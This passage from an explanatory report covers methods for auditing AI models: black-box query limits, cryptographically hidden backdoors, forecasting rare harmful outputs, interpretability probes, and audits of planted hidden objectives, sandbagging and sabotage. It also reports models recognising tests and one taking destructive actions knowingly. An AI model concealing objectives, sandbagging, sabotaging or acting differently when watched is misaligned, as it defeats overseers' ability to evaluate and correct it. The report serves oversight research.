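The worst-case claim is much harder to prove. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and an examiner who knows nothing about it except its answers. If there are N possible inputs, the examiner has to query all N before declaring the model safe. If any input is left unqueried, a model that fails only on that input would have given the same answers so far as a safe model, so the examiner can't know which one they have.

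Random queries do no better at finding a single fault. An examiner who tests a random half of all inputs will miss the fault half the time, and nobody could test more than a negligible share of the 10^500 possible inputs of 100 word-pieces.

If the fault affects a fraction ε of inputs, each random query misses it with probability 1 − ε, and m queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To find the fault with probability 1 − δ, the examiner therefore needs about

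m = ln(1/δ)/ε

queries. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for a fault that affects one input in 1,000. Finding it takes 2,996 queries for 95 percent confidence and 4,606 for 99 percent. This is the zero-failure bound in reverse, so a fault in one input per billion takes about three billion queries.

A fault that rare in testing might still matter, because the fraction of inputs that trigger it can be very different in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows constantly. An attacker who has found a harmful input can also use it every time.

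Srivastava also proves how large the resulting error can be. Let ε be the share of tests that trigger the fault, d the share of real uses that do, and L the extra harm when it happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Imagine a safe model and an unsafe one that differ only on the triggering inputs. Whatever method the examiner uses to estimate the risk in use from m random tests, for at least one of the two models its average error will be at least

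(dL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If one test in 10,000 triggers the fault, half of real uses trigger it, and L is 1, then after 1,000 tests this is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava describes models in which the inputs that trigger a fault are scattered in a pattern that looks random. Every query then has the same chance of hitting one, so if one input in a million triggers the fault, 10,000 queries have at most a 1 percent chance of finding it.

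Cryptography can make misbehavior even harder to find. Srivastava constructs a model that takes a number and a key, and misbehaves only when the key fits the number. Someone who holds a secret can make a fitting key for any number. An examiner who lacks the secret and can't run the check separately from the model has almost no chance of finding a fitting key, even with a great deal of computing power.

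These theorems prove that such models can exist, not that developers build them. A fault that arises by accident is likely to affect many related inputs, and a tester who sees a near miss can try variations on it. The theorems matter more when a developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, may have hidden a fault deliberately.

### Active Fairness Auditing

An examiner who knows something about the model's structure can need far fewer queries. Earlier, knowing that a rating plan only multiplies its factors cut the number of quotes needed from a trillion to 109. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this idea for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan. The auditor wants to know the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of yes decisions.

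The simplest approach is to query random members of each group. The number of queries needed is then proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. Cutting the error from 5 percentage points to 1 therefore takes 25 times as many queries.

Yan and Zhang instead assume that the auditor knows which family of models the company uses, though not which member of the family. The best fixed procedure works like this:

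1. List every model in the family.
2. Choose the query that will leave the least work to do if the company gives the least helpful answer.
3. Cross out the models that would have answered differently.
4. Repeat until all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, then report the middle of their range.

In a simple case, a lender approves everyone above a cutoff score. If scores run from 1 to 1,024, an auditor can find the cutoff in 10 queries by trying 512 first, then repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range. Anyone who knows the scores in each group can then calculate the exact gap in approval rates.

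For most families, finding the best query takes far too much computing. Yan and Zhang prove that even estimating how many queries the best procedure needs is intractable, and they offer a practical method with similar guarantees. They also analyze a common family in which the model adds up weighted characteristics and approves anyone whose total is high enough. If the characteristics follow a bell curve in each group, the number of queries needed grows with the smaller of d and 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of characteristics and ε is the allowed error. With 20 characteristics and an allowed error of 1 percentage point, d is 20 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

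### Companies that change their answers

A company could also pass an audit and then switch to a less fair model. The auditor can repeat the audit's queries later, so the new model has to give the same answers to them. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate for every model in the family that gives those answers. The lender with a cutoff score can't switch models undetected, because moving the cutoff would change one of the 10 answers.

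This guarantee can require far more queries than an accurate estimate. Suppose a company refuses everyone in one group and can use any rule for the million people in the other. Querying 24 random people in the larger group will estimate the gap between the groups' approval rates to within 25 percentage points at least 90 percent of the time. But if the auditor queries fewer than half a million people and the company refuses them all, it can later approve everyone else, raising the gap from zero to more than 50 points without contradicting any of its answers.

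Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, extend this to large models. They prove that if a company's models can fit any data, no query strategy gives a better manipulation-proof guarantee than random sampling, because an answer about one person then gives no information about anyone else. In their experiments with common types of model, the more flexible ones were also harder to audit robustly. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

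A trained model does not answer each question independently, so the theorem describes what a company could do more than what it is likely to do. It is still a problem for auditors of frontier models, which are among the most flexible models ever built. The manipulation-proof guarantee also requires the company to keep the model's old answers unchanged, but even an honest developer changes many answers whenever it improves a model.

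A dishonest company can also cheat during the audit by falsifying answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how many it would have to falsify. In an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers can hide a gap of one point. If the auditor already knows the true answers for 20 of the 400 people, and the company can't tell which 20, the auditor has only about a 10 percent chance of catching the company.

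They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches itself, and deleted the ads that came up.

One way to deter a company from falsifying its answers is to hide the audit's questions inside a much larger set. The company has to answer all of them first, and a cryptographic method then lets the auditor read only the answers it wants without revealing which ones. To be confident of passing, the company would have to falsify many more answers, which would make it easier to catch. This doesn't help if the company answers honestly during the audit and changes the model afterwards.

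Companies also have a legitimate worry, because an auditor who can recover a model from its answers can copy it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that combine one person from each protected group, so the auditor learns about differences in treatment without seeing individual predictions.

### Forecasting rare behavior

All the bounds so far treat a test as a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. An examiner who tries two queries once each may get a refusal both times, even if one query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance.

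The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise with the size of the set, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way that they could extrapolate:

1. Take a few hundred or a thousand queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
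3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means it shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the top query in 100,000 is therefore 10^−1.78, or about 1.7 percent.

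Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the results for much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the most dangerous query, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

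The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were off by no more than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to look for problems, but they would be a weak basis for a certificate.

Most of the experiments used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate, but it ignores every other way of saying the same thing and requires access to the model's word probabilities, which an ordinary user may not have. In a smaller experiment, the team instead sampled at least 100 full answers to each query. The forecasts were correct 75 percent of the time about whether more than half the answers to the worst query would contain harmful instructions.

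The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they couldn't test this because generating enough queries would cost too much. They also assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers have a strong reason to send different ones. A fault that depends on a secret phrase would not affect the ten highest scores, so the forecast would miss it.

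Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling also takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

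The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimates for 30 percent of the reworded requests also predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent well. However, the split was random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides, which made the task easier than predicting new kinds of request. The method needs the model's weights, so an examiner with only black-box access can't use it.

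### What a single failure proves

Black-box tests can prove that a capability or fault exists, because one observation is enough. A model that writes a working cyberattack has that capability, even if it refuses every later request. Similarly, a single clear price difference between matched drivers showed that an Italian insurer's prices depended on birthplace.

An examiner who finds a dangerous capability must still rule out a mistake, usually by reproducing the result. Kaur calculates that if the procedure wrongly reports such a capability 1 percent of the time, a positive result multiplies the odds that the capability is real by about 100. When the capability appears only rarely, finding nothing hardly changes those odds.

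One failure refutes the claim that a model never fails, but is much weaker evidence of how often it fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses the example of an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Its users may be satisfied if such errors happen once in 10,000 images. If an examiner suspects a failure rate of 1 percent and runs 520 tests, they should expect about five failures, so seeing only one is evidence that the rate is lower.

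A failed search for a capability can also be good evidence if the search was skilled. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one of their campaigns fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all failing, to provide equally strong evidence if each prompt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 1 in 2,000 chance against an acceptable one. But if the team succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models instead of 10, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case.

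A team's whole testing campaign counts as a single test, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier answers. A developer can find out how often such a team succeeds by running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testers draw the capability out.

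## What access to a model's internals and training records adds

An examiner with access to a model's internals can look for faults without first finding a query that triggers them. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for this access because it allows stronger tests, further training and direct study of how the model works. They argued separately for access to the records of how the developer built the model. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured some of these advantages, and the results support access to internals less clearly than the 2024 argument did.

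### A coefficient and a weight

In the GLM described earlier, a coefficient of 0.336 meant that a recent accident multiplied any driver's price by 1.4.

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the surcharge instead. Let a be 1 for a driver with a recent accident and y be 1 for a young driver, and let each be 0 otherwise. One unit of the network computes

h = max(0, 2a + y − 2),

and the network adds 0.336h to the logarithm of the price. A young driver with an accident has h = 1 and pays 1.4 times as much. An older driver with an accident has h = 0 and pays nothing extra. The weight of 2 on accidents therefore has no effect that a reviewer could state without mentioning the driver's age.

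The weight on accidents can also change without affecting anyone's price. If the insurer multiplies all three numbers inside the brackets by 10 and divides 0.336 by 10, that weight becomes 20, but every customer pays the same as before. A frontier model has a vast number of such weights, and each unit's output feeds into many others. White-box access lets a reviewer read a GLM, but with a network it mostly helps an examiner run better experiments.

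### Stronger tests and further training

One of those experiments is a faster search for inputs that make the model fail. The search uses the gradient, which measures how much an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Someone who has the weights can calculate the whole gradient at once by working backward through the network. The simplest black-box method estimates it by changing one number at a time and comparing the outputs. A color image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so this method needs 150,529 queries for each step of the search. Better methods need fewer, but Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

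Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds. By 2024, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had been developed as white-box attacks on a model with public weights, then found to work on the closed models too. An examiner with only black-box access can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access, as long as the two models share the weakness.

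The two kinds of search also find different failures. Black-box methods often produce ordinary sentences, while white-box methods can produce gibberish-looking strings that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

An examiner can also disturb the activations directly, without searching for a text that has the same effect. If the model still behaves well, the examiner has stronger evidence about its worst case, because the test covered internal states that no known prompt produces. The estimates of rare harmful answers by Angell and colleagues, described earlier, relied on a similar change.

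An examiner with only black-box access also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. An examiner who queried only Fable 5.1 could badly underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

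Further training gives an examiner another way to look for dormant abilities, such as knowledge that a developer has only taught the model to withhold. The retraining of the filtered models described earlier was such a test. Querying those models could not have shown how far into retraining they would still lack the missing knowledge.

Even an examiner who is allowed to train the model can reach the wrong verdict. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models. Tossing a coin for each model would get half of them right on average.

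### Looking for a concept inside the model

Casper and colleagues also argue that internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which a finite number of queries can't do without further assumptions. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A tester can ask the same question as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, as in the matched pairs of Italian insurance quotes, but this covers only the questions the tester thinks of.

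With white-box access, the tester can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. In the usual form, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b)),

where v is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted on labeled examples, and p is the estimated probability that the user is, say, conservative. If no probe can tell the two kinds of user apart, the model has no information about their politics to pander to, whatever the question.

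That would be strong evidence, but an examiner will rarely get it. A capable model has to read what the user wrote, so its activations will almost certainly contain the user's stated politics. A successful probe then shows only that the information is present. An insurer's records of cars and jobs also contain information about gender, but that doesn't prove its prices depend on gender. To find out whether the model uses the information, the examiner has to change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes. A failed probe is ambiguous too, since the information may be there in a form a simple classifier can't detect.

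A probe finds only what the examiner thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. They rewrite each list of activations as a sum,

v ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern from a long list, and nearly all the f's are zero for any one piece of text. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts that make a pattern active and gives it a label, such as "criticism of government". The label is a guess about what the pattern represents, and somebody still has to test it.

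### What the records add

A developer's records can show an examiner things that cannot be read from the weights. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. Training data also help an examiner judge whether someone has poisoned the model, or whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully.

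Other records improve the examiner's own tests. A developer may spend weeks or months finding settings that make further training work well, and an examiner who has to guess them may wrongly conclude that a model can't learn something. Reports of internal tests show which problems the developer already knows about, so the examiner can spend limited time on others. If records show that the people the developer paid to rate answers were an unrepresentative group, the examiner knows which biases to look for.

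Records also show what the developer knew and how it responded. Like the number of variables an insurer tried, this information cannot be recovered from the final model.

Google argued the opposite in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right about code alone, because the same training program can produce very different models from different data, but it doesn't apply to the training data, internal test results or reasons for design choices. By July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, was arguing that outside assessments of training runs should become a standard part of frontier AI safety.

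Developers worry that examiners will leak the weights or the trade secrets around them. One proposal is to give examiners full access to a mock model and mock data, so they can develop tests that the developer then runs on the real model and data. Another is to have examiners work on site, as Florida's inspectors of hurricane models do at developers' offices and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Withholding the weights doesn't always protect them, because someone may be able to reconstruct them from other internal measurements.

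### The hidden-objective experiment

AI researchers have tested auditors by planting faults for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a high score from the system that grades it, whether or not the result is what its developers wanted, which is a form of reward hacking. They then trained the model further to conceal this objective.

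*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective.

Three successes in four attempts are encouraging, but they can't show which form of access led to the successes, because auditors vary in skill and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to repeat the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing the model.

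When the agent worked alone, it found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time, but somebody would have to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

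Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to winning, so an audit with white-box access but no training records would have lacked one of the two. The figures may be too high for other cases, because Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them.

*AuditBench* extends the test to many more models. The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behavior through either documents describing it or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

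| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A black-box tool it operated itself (three versions) | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same tools, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best white-box tools did better than the honesty tool, but none matched the best black-box tools. On the easiest models to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. No tool improved much on ordinary chat for the hardest group, the models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and also had the stronger training.

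Access to internals did help the agent find some behaviors. One set of models was biased against AI regulation. On one of these models, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed patterns related to regulation and criticism of government. But with two of the improved black-box tools, it found the bias in 15.

Another behavior was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation did help, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This black-box tool had recovered a trace of the training data, but an examiner with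 the training records could have read the data directly. *AuditBench* did not give its agent those records, so it can't show how a search of them would have compared.

The poor white-box results were also partly due to the agent. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed patterns about the input and output formats of programming contests, a clue to the hidden behavior of writing code that only appeared to solve impossible problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same evidence.

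On the other hand, real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations, but a fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not leave such traces.

A test on a newer model used no internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and kept two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human researcher reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Someone guessing at random would get all five right once in 32 tries.

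The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs without help. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these didn't show up in its overall summary or averages. Suppose 10 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehavior and would otherwise have scored 2. The average rises by less than 0.04, and an ordinary difference between two models can hide that. The human found the examples by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

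This is good evidence that queries can expose a model that does not conceal its behavior. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, and they name models that recognize tests as a harder case for future work.

### How often models recognize tests

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Developers now report signs of this recognition in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Developers can look for these signs in what the model writes and in its activations.

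In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model had often written that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognized the other tests in the set, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

Internal measurements matter most when a model stops writing remarks about being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 made them less often than its predecessor, which would normally count as an improvement. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's warning that further internal and external analysis confounded this result. The model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

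*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives the most detailed figures. In about 29 percent of conversations in the main set of behavioral tests, the model's activations suggested that it had considered the possibility that it was being tested. The table gives the results for individual turns.

| Sign that the model recognized a test | Share of turns |
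|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the written output only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the output would have found recognition in 1.1 percent of turns, while the activations showed it in 6.8 percent. Anthropic considered the rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

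The table also shows that the internal measure misses cases. The model wrote about being tested in 1.1 percent of all turns, but the measure clearly detected this in only 0.3 percent of all turns. If the two measures missed cases independently, the true rate would be about 6.8 × 1.1 / 0.3, or 25 percent of turns. This is only a rough illustration, because the misses may well not be independent and 0.3 is rounded. But since the internal measure missed most of the cases in which the model wrote about being tested, it probably also missed some in which the model didn't write about it.

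Later system cards don't show a simple trend. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that model's card, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent models on one measure, but data from an automated auditor suggested the opposite. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's written outputs showed recognition of tests significantly more often than those of earlier models, and that its activations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effect on behavior had so far been modest.

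Anthropic's June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. An examiner who saw only the behavior could have mistaken them for errors.

The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same card that, in coding exercises where the risk of gaming the grader was high, about 24 percent of training episodes contained hidden signs that the model was aware of being graded. This awareness changed how the model presented its work, with more hedging and displays of openness, but did not change the code.

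An examiner can't rely on the model's written reasoning instead. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes there, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made all these measurements on its own models, so they don't show how often other companies' models recognize tests.

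### How interpretations can mislead

Activations are lists of numbers, and every statement about what they mean comes from another tool that can be wrong. A natural language autoencoder, for example, describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, which are easy to read but sometimes false. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes changes that reduced the number of false claims and improved the tool's performance on auditing tasks. It also reports that the tool improved at all of these tasks early in training but could get worse at some of them with longer training. An examiner therefore can't assume that the tool trained longest is the most reliable.

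Changing the activations can also create false evidence. The honesty tool in *AuditBench* performed poorly partly because models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. Asking the model to explain itself is also unreliable, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations tend not to match their reasoning.

Examiners can test an interpretation tool on models with known planted faults before they rely on it, although a tool that finds planted faults may still miss accidental ones. Even better tools can't guarantee detection, because cryptographers have proved that some planted faults can escape any practical inspection, even by someone who has all the weights.

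### Simple models or targeted explanations

Regulators could avoid these problems by allowing only models that a person can read. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask when this is worth the loss of accuracy. They consider a regulator and a lender who want somewhat different things from a credit score. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to examine in full, so the regulator can either require a simple model or allow the complex one and control a short explanation of it.

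The explanation works like this:

1. The regulator chooses a few variables, such as five out of several hundred.
2. It fits a linear regression of the model's predictions on those variables.
3. It requires the resulting coefficients to match values it has set.
4. The lender adjusts the model to comply, and keeps its own preferred predictions for everything the five variables don't capture.

Let f be the lender's ideal prediction, f* the regulator's, and x the few variables in the explanation. In the version of the problem that Blattner and colleagues solve, the regulator does better with the complex model exactly when

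min_β E[(f − f* − xβ)²] < min_β E[(f* − xβ)²].

The left side is how much of the disagreement the best short explanation misses, and the right side is how much of the regulator's ideal model a simple model misses. Suppose the regulator and the firm agree about hundreds of variables and disagree only about home-equity loans, which the regulator considers a bad sign in a recession. One variable describes the whole disagreement, but no simple model comes close to the ideal score, so the regulator should allow the complex model and check how it treats those loans. A simple model is better if it loses little accuracy, or if the disagreement is large and hard to describe.

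Blattner and colleagues recommend explaining a model with the variables that best describe the disagreement, rather than those that best summarize its predictions overall, as many explanation tools do. If the regulator is worried about a gap between racial groups, the recommended variables are the ones that best predict a person's group, which makes them the most likely proxies for race.

They tested this on the credit records of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. They assumed the lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent.

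| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted explanation, the lender's model was more accurate than the simple model and more equal between groups. The gap in approvals vanished, but a four-point gap in the predictions remained, so a different cutoff could bring some of the approval gap back. In a second test, where the regulator cared about errors in a recession, the targeted explanation was only slightly better than the general one. The error was 0.1778 without a constraint, 0.1564 with the general explanation, and 0.1555 with the targeted one.

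A regulator could calculate these explanations without seeing the model's weights. It would need the model's predictions for a large set of real applicants, those applicants' characteristics, and an estimate of each one's racial group. For a credit or insurance model, these records may therefore be more useful than the internals.

A regulator can't require a simple model in place of frontier AI, because no GLM can write software or answer questions in ordinary language. The regulator can still ask for targeted explanations if it knows what it is worried about. One example is a probe for whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, which ignores nearly everything else the model does. If a model has an objective that nobody suspects, the examiner has nothing specific to ask about and has to begin with a broad search of the model's behavior, internals and training data.

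## How frontier AI developers are examined now

Under prior approval, an insurer can't use a rate until the state accepts it, but a developer can release a frontier model in the EU, California or New York without asking anyone's permission. The developer must disclose some documents. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let a few outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### What the law requires

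The EU AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The developer must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request.

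A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires a developer to write a framework stating which risks it will accept. The developer then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model at about the time of release, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. The developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

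The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents. If they are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can also demand access to the model through an ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test the model. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

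California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that the developer uses internally.

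A developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. (Mercury's penalty for unapproved fees reached $27.6 million only because California counted about 184,000 separate transactions.)

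New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The office that oversees it will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also reviews the state's insurance rates.

| | Rate filing under prior approval | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
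| What the company discloses | The rating plan, a description of the data, and its reasons | Technical documents on request; under the code, a risk report on each model | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risk assessments |
| Who receives it | The state insurance department, and often the public | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly the public; the emergency services office gets the reports on incidents and internal use |
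| The standard | Not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | Legal duties to assess and reduce risk; under the code, the developer defines acceptable risk | The developer's own framework |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Usually the insurer | The developer has to show how it complies; the Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine | The state, in court |
| Who can say no | The regulator, before use | The Commission, after release | Nobody |

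The Commission is in a similar position to a file-and-use regulator, who can still intervene later. Californian officials lack even that power to intervene over a frontier model.

The standards differ more than the timing does. A developer could publish a weak framework in California, follow it exactly and comply with that part of the law, and nobody in the state government has to decide whether the framework is good enough. An insurer would be in the same position if it could write its own definition of "excessive". Publication still has some value, because researchers can compare frameworks and a developer that ignores its own promises breaks the law.

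### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model. And the model may recognize the tests.

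METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a broader examination in early 2026, a four-week pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the report.

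On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto them, although it can require redactions of some sensitive material.

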